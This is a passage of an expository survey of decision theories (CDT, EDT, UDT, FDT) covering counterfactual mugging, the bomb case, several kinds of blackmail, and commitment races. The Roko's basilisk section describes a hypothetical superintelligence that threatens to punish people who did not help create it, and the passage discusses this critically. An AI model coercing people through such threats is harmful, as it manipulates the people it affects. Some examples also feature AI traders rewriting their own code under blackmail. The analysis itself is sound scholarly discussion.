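The result doesn't require a perfect predictor. If Omega is equally accurate about people who would pay and people who would refuse, the paying policy is better as long as Omega is right more than 50.5 per cent of the time. At exactly 50.5 per cent, being a payer raises the chance of the prize on heads by one percentage point. Before the toss, this adds $50 to the expected winnings, which equals the expected payment.

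The chooser should refuse under both CDT and EDT. Paying cannot cause them to receive the prize, and because they know the coin landed tails, it isn't evidence that they will receive it either. Nesov also rules out the ordinary reasons for paying. The chooser will never meet Omega again. If there are many parallel worlds, the coin landed tails in almost all of them, so the chooser isn't paying to enrich a counterpart elsewhere. Someone who had heard about the arrangement in advance could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 for refusing, but this chooser learned of it only after the toss.

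One commenter on Nesov's post defends paying by imagining that the coin had landed heads and Omega said it would have handed over $10,000 had it not predicted a refusal. The chooser would then wish they were the sort of person who pays. Before the toss, heads and tails are equally likely, so the chooser should want to be that sort of person, which involves paying when the coin lands tails. Another commenter answers that the coin has already landed, and that paying now does not raise anyone's chance of getting $10,000. Both commenters describe the situation accurately, but they differ over whether the chooser is deciding for a person who might see either side of the coin or for one who has seen tails.

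A third commenter offers an everyday version. A lottery with a $10,000 prize has two tickets left at $100 each. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. Many people would pay him, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But they might pay because they value Bob's friendship or want similar favours from him in future, and Nesov's chooser has no such reasons.

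### Updateless decision theory

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, gives the calculation made before the toss priority over the one made after it. The chooser starts by listing every situation they might have faced, including situations they now know did not arise. They then list the policies, each of which assigns an act to every one of those situations. For each policy they calculate:

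EU_U(π) = Σ P_π(o) × U(o)

Here π is a policy, and P_π(o) is the prior probability of outcome o supposing that the chooser follows π, based on the credences they had before learning which situation they were in. This probability takes account of how any predictor responds to the policy. The chooser then does whatever the best policy assigns to their actual situation, without recalculating using what they have since learned.

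In counterfactual mugging, the two situations are heads and tails, and the chooser is asked for $100 only after tails. There are therefore two policies, paying and refusing. The chooser pays because that policy has an expected value of $4,950, compared with $0 for refusing.

UDT's name can suggest that people who follow it ignore what they learn. MacAskill raises this worry with the example of someone who used to think they would prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. If they must choose what is best by their prior credences, it seems they should order avocado. Abram Demski replies that policies can make use of information. Suppose the prior credence in preferring avocado was 0.6. A policy of always ordering avocado had a 60 per cent chance of yielding the better sandwich, but a policy of tasting both and ordering the favourite was certain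 to. UDT therefore favours ordering hummus. The chooser uses what they have learned to pick an act under the policy, but still compares policies using their prior credences.

Demski also describes UDT in the language of game theory. We can draw a decision problem as a tree in which some branches depend on chance and others on the chooser. A strategy is optimal for the whole tree if no other has a higher expected value at the start. Game theorists often add that each part of a strategy must be optimal for someone who starts at that point in the tree. UDT drops this second requirement, so it can recommend paying in the tails branch even though paying isn't optimal for someone who starts there.

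### Functional decision theory

In functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares introduced, the chooser treats their decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function whose inputs are their beliefs, goals and observations.

Next, the chooser works out what depends on that output, including their own act and the forecast of a predictor who models how they reason. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the chooser and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each adding 6288 and 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both work properly, they display 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares use the term "subjunctive dependence" for the way two systems depend on a function they both compute.

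For each option, the chooser supposes that the function outputs that option, changes everything that depends on the output and leaves everything else as it was:

EU_F(A) = Σ P(f(x) = A □→ o) × U(o)

In this formula, f is the decision procedure and x is what the chooser has observed. P(f(x) = A □→ o) is the chooser's credence that o would happen if the procedure gave A in response to x. The chooser takes the option with the highest total.

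Someone who follows FDT takes one box in the original Newcomb's problem, because the prediction depends on the output of their decision procedure. They smoke in the smoking lesion case, because the lesion does not model their reasoning. To show that the cases differ, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a causal reasoner two binding commitments, one to take one box and one to give up smoking. The causal reasoner eagerly accepts the first if it takes effect before the prediction, since it makes the million more likely, but turns down the second because it does nothing to prevent cancer.

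With transparent boxes, x is the sight of two full boxes. A causal reasoner uses x to rule out an empty second box. Someone who follows FDT uses x only to identify which output of the function they are deciding. When they suppose that the output is "take both", they therefore imagine that the predictor probably left the second box empty and that they never saw it full. The totals are those in the table, so they leave the $1,000 behind. The same reasoning leads them to pay in counterfactual mugging.

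| | What the chooser supposes | How the chooser uses an observation |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | They learn that they perform the act | To revise the probabilities |
| CDT | They perform the act, and only its effects change | To revise the probabilities |
| UDT | They follow a whole policy | To find the act that the policy assigns |
| FDT | Their decision procedure gives a certain output | To find which output they are deciding |

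UDT and FDT give the same advice in both of this section's main cases, but they require the chooser to set aside different knowledge. A chooser following UDT weighs policies without using anything they have learned since the prior. FDT also requires them to set aside some mathematics, because a function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, and supposing a different output means supposing something mathematically impossible.

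Another difference is that FDT includes a rule about which things vary with the choice, whereas in the UDT formula this depends on how we interpret P_π(o). If we read P_π(o) as an ordinary conditional probability, a policy of not smoking could count as evidence of having no lesion. A smaller difference is that an FDT chooser supposes one output at a time and keeps their credences about what they would do in other situations. Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a form of FDT that compares whole policies, which matters in some problems with several agents.

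### The bomb and other known losses

MacAskill objects that both theories violate a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: someone who knows exactly what each option would yield should take the one that yields most. He illustrates this with a case in which following the best policy is fatal.

The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn the chooser to death. A long-dead predictor simulated the chooser and put the bomb there if and only if she predicted that they would take the right-hand box. Her failure rate is one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying that she had predicted "right".

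According to MacAskill, FDT implies that the chooser should take the left-hand box and burn. Suppose that burning to death is as bad as losing D dollars. Taking the left-hand box even after seeing the bomb has an expected cost of D divided by a trillion trillion, because the chooser sees the bomb only if the predictor has made a mistake. Always taking the right-hand box costs $100, so the left-hand policy is better unless D is more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. If D were $10 million and the predictor failed once in a thousand times, the left-hand policy would cost $10,000 on average, and the chooser should pay the $100. The recommendation to burn therefore depends on the predictor's stipulated accuracy, not on a general indifference to death.

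A commenter on MacAskill's essay points out that the story doesn't specify what the simulated chooser saw. If the simulation showed an empty left-hand box, the best policy is to take that box when it is empty and the right-hand box when the left one contains a bomb, so someone who follows UDT survives. MacAskill's objection works only if the simulated chooser saw a bomb.

On that reading, a chooser who sees the bomb cannot tell whether they are the real person or the simulation. People who care only about themselves would take the right-hand box, because it saves their life if they are real and makes no difference to them if they are simulated. The commenter thinks that UDT cannot accommodate this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking which person in the history is the chooser. That is a serious limitation for a theory of how human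 beings should choose.

Demski defends taking the left-hand box by comparing the chooser to a gambler who has lost a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour. The loss does not show that he was wrong to bet. But the chooser, unlike a gambler who has already lost, can still avoid the loss by paying $100. The comparison works only if people must honour a good bet that they never agreed to. Demski also argues that a decision problem should specify how people come to face it, and that we should judge a way of deciding by its results across everyone who might face the problem. MacAskill's principle refers only to what the chooser knows now, so each side rejects the other's starting point. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls FDT's verdicts in such cases "insane" but concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

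Critics have continued to produce such cases. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) imagines a predictor who puts everyone to sleep and wakes only those he predicts will painfully cut off a leg thirty years later. The predictor is right 99.9 per cent of the time. By FDT, someone who has been awake for thirty years should cut off their leg, although doing so can no longer help them. The case has the same structure as Parfit's, with a leg in place of the $1,000. If structure is all that matters, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, people who would pay the driver should also cut off the leg, provided that waking is worth more to them than the leg. Readers who find that absurd have a reason to reconsider paying the driver, or to think that the promise was the reason to pay.

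*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) defends these theories by making something like the promise central. It presents them as advice about cooperating with one's past self, which it treats as a consideration separate from decision theory. It keeps their practical recommendations but suggests that people will find them less absurd when framed this way. The idea suits the traveller, who made a promise in the desert, better than Nesov's chooser, whose past self had never heard of Omega and had no plan for the present self to honour.

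### What it means for the output to be different

Another difficulty for FDT is that its calculations depend on supposing mathematical falsehoods. Yudkowsky and Soares say the theory's main drawback relative to CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of such suppositions.

Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, explains why the gap matters. In mathematics, anything follows from a contradiction. If the function in fact outputs "one box" and we suppose that it outputs "both", we can derive that the second box is empty, that it holds a million and that it contains a round square. To avoid this, the chooser would have to keep believing basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out, and such credences break the ordinary laws of probability. Schwarz also asks whether the function would still give the same answers to other problems if it gave a different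 answer to one.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about claims that may be impossible, such as the claim that the twin prime conjecture is false and only finitely many pairs of primes differ by two. But nobody knows whether that conjecture is true, whereas someone who follows FDT may be almost sure what their procedure outputs and must still work out what would happen if it output something else.

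They also argue that causal reasoners have a similar problem. They compare imagining taking one box while the prediction stays at "both" to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048. Schwarz denies this. When causal reasoners imagine taking one box, they imagine that their decision procedure led them to do so and that the predictor was wrong, which is possible because the predictor is fallible.

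Schwarz suggests a simpler supposition, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", which could be true or false without any change to mathematics. It would also concern only the chooser, whereas FDT's supposition covers everyone who uses the same procedure, which has strange results. Suppose someone knows that having children would make them miserable, and believes that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, they would probably never have existed. They would rather be miserable than never have existed, so FDT tells them to have children, even though their decision cannot affect whether they were born.

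MacAskill questions whether there is a fact about which systems run the same procedure. He describes a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. If people there read the minus sign as we do, the calculator computes something different from ours, but if they use it to mark positive numbers, the same physical device computes the same thing as ours. He concludes that whether a predictor has run the chooser's procedure likewise depends on how we interpret her machinery.

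Many predictors would not be running the chooser's algorithm on any interpretation. A predictor might rely only on the fact that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Under FDT, the chooser should then take both boxes, since nationality is only correlated with the choice. MacAskill thinks this undermines the theory, because the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. Demski replies that taking both boxes may be right when the prediction is this crude. He adds that a Scot who imagines deciding differently might have to imagine some other Scots doing so too, if they share a reason for their choice.

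Bentham's Bulldog argues that the same problem arises with more sophisticated predictors, since even one who runs a computer model of the chooser will probably use a program that differs from the chooser's own reasoning. The chooser must then know how the program's output would change if the output of their own reasoning did. We could answer with conditional credences, by asking what the chooser would expect the program to output on learning their own output. But this turns FDT into an updateless form of EDT, which can again favour not smoking because abstaining is evidence that the chooser has no lesion.

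*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends FDT by stipulating that the forecast and the choice both depend on the chooser's decision procedure. It argues that the chooser must then take one box. This makes FDT's advice definite wherever an author stipulates that connection, but a chooser who knows only the predictor's record can't learn from this argument whether the connection exists.

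Demski considers the difficulty serious but thinks CDT has a similar one, since causal reasoners also need to be told, or to find out, what their acts influence. CDT is still better off, however. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the computer scientist Judea Pearl has shown how to infer causes from observation and experiment, and that nobody has an equivalent method for subjunctive dependence.

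### Which earlier beliefs to use

UDT avoids some of these problems when the story specifies how the predictor responds to each policy. But the chooser still needs a prior, and it is unclear which earlier state of belief it should come from.

In counterfactual mugging, the $4,950 is the expected value of a policy of paying, calculated for someone who knows Omega's rule and that the coin is fair, but not how it landed. Nesov's chooser was never in that position, because they learned the rule and the result together. The calculation therefore has to use the credences of an imagined person who knows only some of what the chooser knows now.

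The advice can depend on what this person forgets. If h is their credence in heads, paying has an expected value of $10,000h − $100(1 − h), which is positive only if h is greater than 1/101. Suppose the chooser glimpsed the coin before Omega spoke and became 99.5 per cent sure that it had landed tails. If the prior includes the glimpse, paying has an expected value of −$49.50 and the chooser should refuse. If the prior leaves the glimpse out, the expected value is $4,950 again and the chooser should pay.

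A strict follower of UDT would ignore the glimpse because the chooser observed it. But the chooser also learned from observation that coins are usually fair, that Omega is honest and that it can predict people. Without this knowledge, they have little basis for estimating the value of paying. They might give Omega no more weight than a being that rewards people for refusing Omega, which one commenter on Nesov's post calls No-mega. Using the chooser's actual past beliefs instead doesn't solve the problem, since people have often held foolish beliefs that they would not want to govern their present choices.

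The same difficulty arises when the uncertainty is about mathematics. Omega could replace the coin flip with whether some distant digit of π is odd. An agent who has since calculated the digit must judge the policy as if they had not, so they need a prior that gives both answers some probability, even though one is mathematically impossible. There is no obvious rule for how much other mathematics they should forget along with the digit.

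Demski answers that the prior comes from the description of the decision problem, which includes how likely people are to end up in each situation. This works for Nesov's fair coin, because he states the probabilities. Someone who meets a powerful stranger has no such description, and must decide which possible encounters to count and how probable each one was.

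## Threats that depend on a prediction of whether the victim will pay

Newcomb's predictor has already filled the second box or left it empty when the chooser decides, so the chooser need not wonder whether the predictor will follow through. A blackmailer, however, has yet to act when the victim decides whether to pay. If the victim refuses, the blackmailer has failed to get the money, and carrying out the threat usually leaves her worse off, for example by taking up her time, exposing her to arrest or giving away the secret she was hoping to sell. A victim who sees this may doubt that she will carry it out.

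### Credibility and commitment

The economist Thomas Schelling discussed this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A threat is credible if the victim has good reason to expect the threatener to carry it out. Schelling saw that people can make threats credible by giving up the freedom to back down. An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, so its enemy has to expect a fight. A blackmailer could set a computer to publish photographs on Friday unless a payment arrives, then throw away the password. Her threat is then credible whatever she would prefer to do, as long as the victim knows about the arrangement before deciding.

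Victims can commit themselves too. A family whose money is in a trust that forbids ransom payments is a poor target for kidnappers who know the terms. Without such a device, a victim's refusal may be no more credible than a blackmailer's threat. Schwarz describes a man who could expose his blackmailer only by making his own indiscretion public. He would rather pay, and the blackmailer can work that out. If she thought him irrational enough to ruin them both, she would leave him alone. Schwarz uses the case to illustrate the standard view that people are sometimes better off being irrational.

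It may not be possible to commit oneself to an act simply by forming an intention. In the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983), a billionaire will pay someone $1 million if, at midnight, they intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make them painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money arrives in the morning, and they are free to change their mind afterwards. Kavka argued that a rational person can't win the money, because they know they will have no reason to drink the toxin, and nobody can intend to do what they know they won't do. David Gauthier disagreed, arguing that someone who has sincerely formed the intention should drink it. The puzzle grew out of Kavka's work on nuclear deterrence. A government may want to intend retaliation because the intention could prevent an attack, but after an attack, retaliation would only kill more people.

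### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who writes a computer program to make her threat credible. She has information that would incriminate both her and her victim, and the program will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she can't stop it. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, so she runs the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. The program then sends the victim a letter. Suppose for now that her predictions are always right.

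Someone who receives the letter should pay, according to both CDT and EDT. The program is running regardless of what they do next, so a causal reasoner compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000. An evidential reasoner makes the same comparison, because they already know that the letter has come and paying gives no further evidence about that. The blackmailer can follow this reasoning too, so she runs the program against both reasoners.

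Before she made her prediction, both would have paid for a way to bind themselves to refuse. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue that in a similar case, someone who follows CDT should pay if they receive the demand themselves, but if they are designing an agent to face the blackmailer, they should design one that refuses.

Someone who follows FDT refuses to pay even after receiving the letter. They reason that if their decision procedure output "refuse" on seeing a letter, the blackmailer would have foreseen this and never run the program. If it output "pay", she would have run the program and they would lose $1,000. Someone who follows UDT also refuses, because a policy of refusing costs nothing and a policy of paying costs $1,000.

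If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, nobody who would refuse to pay ever receives a letter, so the advice to refuse never loses anyone money. The advice is harder to accept when the blackmailer makes mistakes, because a person whose policy is to refuse will then sometimes receive a letter and lose $1,000,000 that they could have saved for $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this consequence. They add that someone following FDT wouldn't want to switch to CDT even after receiving a letter, because supposing that their procedure allows such a switch would mean supposing that they had been an attractive target all along. For anyone who accepts MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, this case raises the same problem as the bomb case, with a smaller loss.

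### When refusing is the better policy

People who refuse suffer rare disasters, and people who pay suffer regular small losses. To compare them, let R be the chance that the blackmailer threatens someone who would refuse, and P the chance that she threatens someone who would pay. Let H be the harm and C the price she demands. If the harm always follows refusal and never follows payment, refusing is the better policy when:

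R × H < P × C

The left-hand side is the expected loss of someone who would refuse, and the right-hand side is that of someone who would pay.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a blackmailer who always recognises people who would pay, but mistakes a refuser for a payer nine times in 10,000. A refuser then loses 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average and a payer loses $1,000, so refusing is better. The two policies are equally good at an error rate of 0.1 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that the victim should pay if the rate is 0.011 per cent, but this is presumably a slip for 0.11 per cent, because at 0.011 per cent a refuser would lose only $110 on average.

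A blackmailer might also overlook some people who would pay. Suppose she makes both kinds of mistake with the same probability, e. She then threatens refusers with probability e and payers with probability 1 − e, and refusing is better when:

1,000,000e < 1,000(1 − e)

This simplifies to e < 1/1,001, so she must be wrong in fewer than one in 1,001 cases. But in Newcomb's problem, taking one box is the better policy even if the predictor is barely more accurate than a coin toss. The amounts of money are the same in both problems, but people who take one box give up $1,000 for a better chance of $1,000,000, while people who refuse blackmail risk $1,000,000 to save $1,000.

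Refusing to pay is the better policy if the blackmailer's error rate in predicting the victim's response is below C/(C + H), where C is the price demanded and H is the harm threatened. In one of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, a researcher can release a computer virus that would cause a market crash and cost both him and his victim $150 million. He demands $100 million to deactivate it. Refusing is the better policy as long as his predictions are wrong less than 40 per cent of the time. The smaller the demand is relative to the harm, the more accurate the blackmailer must be for refusal to be better. If the demand were $1,000 and the harm a trillion dollars, he would have to err less than about once in a billion cases.

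### Threateners who don't spare refusers

Refusing can be the better policy only because the blackmailer usually doesn't threaten people who would refuse. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, she avoids them because publishing the information would ruin her too, but other threateners may have no such reason.

A threatener might send the same letter to everybody, perhaps because letters are cheap. R and P are then both 1, and nobody's policy affects whether they receive a letter. Whether it is better to pay depends on how often she carries out the threat. If she harms a fraction f of the people who refuse, a refuser loses $1,000,000 × f on average, so paying is better when f is above one in a thousand. Causal, evidential and policy-based theories agree about this case, because she makes no prediction that the choice could be linked to. Mass emails claiming that a hacker has filmed the recipient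 through their webcam are an example. Recipients do well to delete them, because the senders almost never have any film.

A vengeful threatener harms everyone who would refuse, no matter how much worse off this leaves her. Being predictable doesn't protect a refuser from her, because the better she predicts, the more likely she is to identify and harm them.

| Threatener | Average loss for people who would pay | Average loss for people who would refuse | Better policy |
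|---|---|---|---|
| Selective: threatens only people she expects to pay, and errs once in 10,000 cases | $999.90 | $100 | Refuse |
| Indiscriminate: threatens everyone, and harms a fraction f of those who refuse | $1,000 | $1,000,000 × f | Refuse if f is below 0.001 |
| Vengeful: harms everyone who would refuse | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Pay |

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that people who follow FDT resist extortion. That is true when the threatener is selective and predicts well enough, but someone following FDT or UDT should pay a vengeful threatener. In both cases, they should choose the policy with the smaller expected loss.

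The chooser will often be unsure which kind of threatener they face. Suppose they think she is either vengeful or selective, with the error rate in the table. The two policies are then equally good if the chooser's credence that she is vengeful is about 0.0009. If it is higher, they should adopt a policy of paying, even if they are more than 99.8 per cent sure that she would usually leave a refuser alone.

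Even when the prior is below that figure, receiving a letter creates a problem. Suppose the chooser's prior credence that the threatener is vengeful is 0.0005, and that a vengeful threatener also sends letters. Refusing has an expected loss of about $600, against about $1,000 for paying, so UDT recommends refusing. But a selective blackmailer rarely writes to people who would refuse, so a refuser who receives a letter should raise their credence that the threatener is vengeful to about 83 per cent. UDT still recommends refusing because it relies on the prior, which now looks badly wrong. The recommendation also depends on whether that prior was 0.0005 or 0.001, and few people could claim to know a stranger's character so precisely.

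### Evidential blackmail

In all these cases, payment at least prevents the harm. Soares and Fallenstein also describe a scheme called evidential blackmail, in which payment prevents nothing. The chooser is an artificially intelligent program that trades on the stock market. It has heard rumours about the head of a company it has invested in, and gives a credence of 0.4 per cent to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can read the trader's source code, and can predict it perfectly, finds out whether the scandal is real. He then sends a message demanding $100 million if and only if one of these is true:

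- there is no scandal, and he predicts that the trader will pay on receiving the message;
- there is a scandal, and he predicts that the trader will refuse.

The message explains this rule but does not reveal which of the two holds.

An evidential reasoner who receives the message should pay. Given the message and a payment, there is certainly no scandal, so the trader loses $100 million. Given the message and a refusal, there certainly is one, so it loses $150 million. But the payment has no effect on whether there is a scandal. We can see what it costs by comparing the two policies before any message arrives:

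Expected loss from paying = (0.996 × $100 million) + (0.004 × $150 million) = $100.2 million

Expected loss from refusing = 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

A trader that pays suffers scandals just as often as one that refuses, and it also hands over $100 million whenever there is no scandal, which is nearly always. For a trader that refuses, the message always means there is a scandal, but receiving it doesn't add to the trader's losses.

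Yudkowsky and Soares give a household version with a demand for $1,000 and a rumour of termites that would do $1,000,000 of damage. They call it XOR blackmail, after the logical "exclusive or" (XOR), because the homeowner gets a letter only if exactly one of two statements is true, that the house has termites or that the homeowner would pay. A homeowner whose policy is to pay therefore gets a letter exactly when the house has no termites, and one whose policy is to refuse gets a letter exactly when it does. Termites are equally likely under both policies, so a policy of paying doesn't protect the house and only ensures that any letter arrives when there are no termites.

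CDT and FDT both recommend refusing, but for different reasons. A homeowner who follows CDT, refuses and has termites thinks that if they had paid, they would still have received the letter and had termites, and would have been $1,000 poorer. In that imagined case, the infallible predictor would have been wrong. A homeowner in the same situation who follows FDT thinks that if they had been someone who pays, they would still have had termites but would never have received the letter.

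An evidential reasoner who heard about the trader's situation in advance would compare $100.2 million with $0.6 million and bind the trader to refuse. A version of EDT that compares whole policies by prior credences therefore also refuses. The problem arises when EDT evaluates the payment as news after learning that the message has arrived.

### Replies on behalf of EDT

The tickle defence, which defenders of EDT use in the smoking lesion case, doesn't help the trader. The researcher's rule links the scandal to the act of paying, and that link remains even if the trader knows every desire that leads to the act. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an evidential reasoner pays even with perfect self-knowledge, and even when sure that they are about to pay. The reasoner would refuse if they gave paying a credence of exactly zero, since probabilities conditional on paying would then be undefined.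 But they would be refusing because of what they already believed about themselves, so EDT would not have guided them to the better choice.

Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, gives a different reply, based on how the researcher predicts the trader's choice. If the researcher does this by simulating the trader, the simulated trader must be unable to tell that it is simulated, or its choice would be a poor guide to the real trader's. A trader that sees the message therefore can't be sure that it is real. In Treutlein's view, this doubt makes the trader's reasoning "more updateless".

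This reply could work, but only if a simulated trader cares about the real trader's money. The simulated trader sees the message whether or not there is a scandal, so seeing it no longer rules out either possibility. The trader's credence in a scandal stays below 1 per cent whether it supposes that it pays or refuses, so refusing looks about $99 million cheaper, even by EDT. The reply fails if the researcher predicts the trader by studying its code without simulating its experience.

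One reader of the essay *anthropic uncertainty in the evidential blackmail problem* on the online forum LessWrong compared blackmail to a violent attack. The reader argued that somebody could attack the followers of any decision theory, so losing to an attacker doesn't make a theory bad. The reader added that people often pay criminals who have locked their computer files, and think they are better off for it. But their situation is closer to mechanical blackmail, in which paying does prevent the harm, so it doesn't support paying the researcher.

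One could also dismiss the case because no such researcher exists. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, respond with an example that needs no unusual predictor. John's kidnappers toss a fair coin to decide whether to torture him or free him unharmed. In each of two rounds they show him a coloured light. The light is red with probability 0.9 if he will be tortured and 0.1 if he will be freed, and otherwise it is green. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that the light is red in any later round. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he will make the same choice every time he sees red.

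John now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is. If he is someone who doesn't pay, his credence that he will be tortured is 0.9. If he is someone who pays, some red lights appear only because he paid, so a red light is weaker evidence of torture. His credence is then about 0.867 in a version where the lights also vary in brightness, which avoids a dispute about how to reason from repeated experiences. EDT therefore recommends paying, although payers and non-payers are tortured equally often.

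David Lewis accused EDT of recommending an irrational policy of managing the news. Isaacs and Levinstein think XOR blackmail supports this accusation and John's case supports it more strongly. They report that Arif Ahmed prefers to reserve the accusation for theories that recommend manipulating one's beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine, which EDT doesn't recommend. They agree, but reply that John's payment is foolish whatever we call it. They also concede that EDT would probably give different advice if it required options to be ratifiable, but they resist adding this requirement, partly because it sometimes rules out every option.

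### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko described a threat from an agent that did not yet exist. He imagined a future superintelligence, an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human, that is otherwise benevolent but punishes anyone who knew it might one day exist and did not work to create it. Its aim is to be created sooner, since people who foresee the punishment have a reason to start work. The scenario is called Roko's basilisk, after a mythical creature that kills with its stare, because only people who have heard of the idea are supposed to be in danger. According to a 2015 account by Rob Bensinger, Roko presented it as an argument against building such a machine.

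For the argument to work, the superintelligence must come to exist, find out who had heard of it and what they did, and be able to harm them. If they have died, it must be able to harm simulations of them, and they must care, while alive, about what happens to those simulations. It must be willing to punish people after they have acted, and people in 2010 must be able to predict that it would. Roko drew on timeless decision theory, an earlier theory of Yudkowsky's that resembles FDT. He reasoned that if two agents knew each other's source code, the later one could influence the earlier one through the threat it was expected to make, without any signal travelling back in time.

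Yudkowsky, a co-founder of LessWrong, called Roko an idiot, took down the post and banned discussion of the subject for five years. He thought the argument failed but worried that a variant might work, and Roko had mentioned someone who had nightmares about the idea. The ban probably brought the basilisk far more attention than the post alone would have. In 2014 Slate called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", while the LessWrong user Gwern wrote that only a few people on the site seemed to take it very seriously.

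The main objection is that later punishment can't change earlier conduct. By the time the superintelligence exists, everyone has either helped or failed to help, so punishing those who failed would use up resources without making it exist any sooner. CDT therefore gives it no reason to punish them, and neither does EDT, since the superintelligence already knows when it came into existence. Yudkowsky made this objection about a friendly superintelligence.

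A superintelligence that followed a policy-based theory might punish people if a policy of punishing was best, much as people pay Omega in counterfactual mugging. Paying Omega is the best policy only because Omega predicts accurately enough. Likewise, a policy of punishing would help the superintelligence only if people in 2010 could tell whether it would really punish them, and acted accordingly. Yudkowsky objected that human beings don't know enough about such an agent to tell. They can only guess, and would make the same guess whether or not it later punished anyone. Its policy then makes no difference to what they do, so even by FDT it has no reason to punish them.

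The basilisk also depends on its targets giving in. If it is selective, it gains nothing by threatening people who would ignore it, so the theories Roko drew on would favour ignoring it. People have most to fear if it is vengeful, but then the argument needs a further reason to expect a benevolent machine to be vengeful. Other LessWrong users imagined a rival superintelligence devoted to preventing the basilisk, which raises the separate question of whether opposite possible threats cancel out.

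### Racing to commit first

A blackmailer may have a reason to become vengeful even if she takes no pleasure in revenge. If her victims know that she would punish refusal at any cost, they pay, and she never has to bear that cost. A victim who has already committed to refusing can get the better of her in the same way. With the sums from mechanical blackmail, the possible results are:

| | Blackmailer commits to punishing refusal | Blackmailer makes no commitment |
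|---|---|---|
| Victim commits to refusing | Each loses $1,000,000 | Nobody loses anything |
| Victim makes no commitment | Victim pays $1,000 | Nobody loses anything |

The blackmailer and the victim each want to commit first, because whoever learns that the other has already committed does best to give in, the victim by paying or the blackmailer by leaving the victim alone. If both commit without knowing what the other has done, each loses $1,000,000 in a dispute over $1,000.

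It would be safer to check whether the other party has committed before committing oneself, but the other party may commit during the check. If the blackmailer can't find out whether a victim has committed to refusing, she expects to gain from committing only if her credence that the victim has done so is below 1/1,001. The error rate in mechanical blackmail has the same threshold, because there too the blackmailer risks $1,000,000 for $1,000. Each party also has a reason to avoid learning about the other's commitment, since anyone who learns of it in time has a reason to give in.

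Prediction makes it harder to say who committed first. In a case that Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail, the victim is again an AI trader, and the researcher with the virus obtains a copy of its original source code. The trader then has a chance to rewrite itself so that it would refuse to pay. The researcher decides whether to release the virus only after that, using the original code to predict whether the trader has rewritten itself and whether it will pay.

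A trader that follows CDT believes it can no longer affect the copy. If it is sure the researcher will predict no rewriting, it expects him to release the virus either way. Rewriting itself would then increase its loss from $100 million to $150 million, so it would pay up to $49 million to avoid being rewritten. Even a trader that had earlier used causal reasoning to adopt the best policy would give in to a researcher who had copied it before then. A trader that follows FDT treats the researcher's prediction and its own choice as depending on the same decision procedure. It therefore rewrites itself and expects him to have predicted this from the old code. In that sense it can commit before he does, although he took his copy first.

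People who follow UDT don't need to rewrite themselves, because they always act on the policy that was best by their prior credences. But a blackmailer can follow UDT as well. Suppose the victim's prior is that blackmailers usually back down when people refuse, and the blackmailer's is that victims usually give in to people who take revenge. If refusing is then the victim's best policy by their own prior, and taking revenge is the blackmailer's, each loses $1,000,000.

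The victim might try to avoid this by refusing selective blackmailers and paying vengeful ones. But a selective blackmailer who foresees this policy can profit by becoming vengeful. To remove that incentive, the victim would also have to refuse anyone who became vengeful to exploit them. The victim could still pay a threatener who would have been vengeful whatever her victims did, but only if they could tell the two kinds of vengeful threatener apart.

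## What losing in such a case shows about a decision theory

Critics of each theory can name a case in which people who follow it lose money or even their lives. Causal reasoners usually leave Newcomb's problem with only $1,000, evidential reasoners pay a researcher and get no protection in return, and people who follow FDT take the box with the bomb. Whether such a loss counts against a theory depends partly on why it happened.

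### Why one-boxers are richer

People who take only the second box in Newcomb's problem usually become millionaires, and people who take both usually don't. *Newcomb University* quotes Arif Ahmed's remark that one-boxing will enrich us as surely as water will wet us. Causal theorists accept that one-boxers usually end up richer, so one-boxers ask them, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

One way to turn this taunt into an argument is to say that the rational choice is the one with the highest average return among people who make it. But Wells points out in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that the evidential formula calculates this average, so the argument assumes that EDT is right. Wells thinks one-boxers do better to argue from the best explanation. They are consistently richer, and they can say this is because they choose rationally and two-boxers don't.

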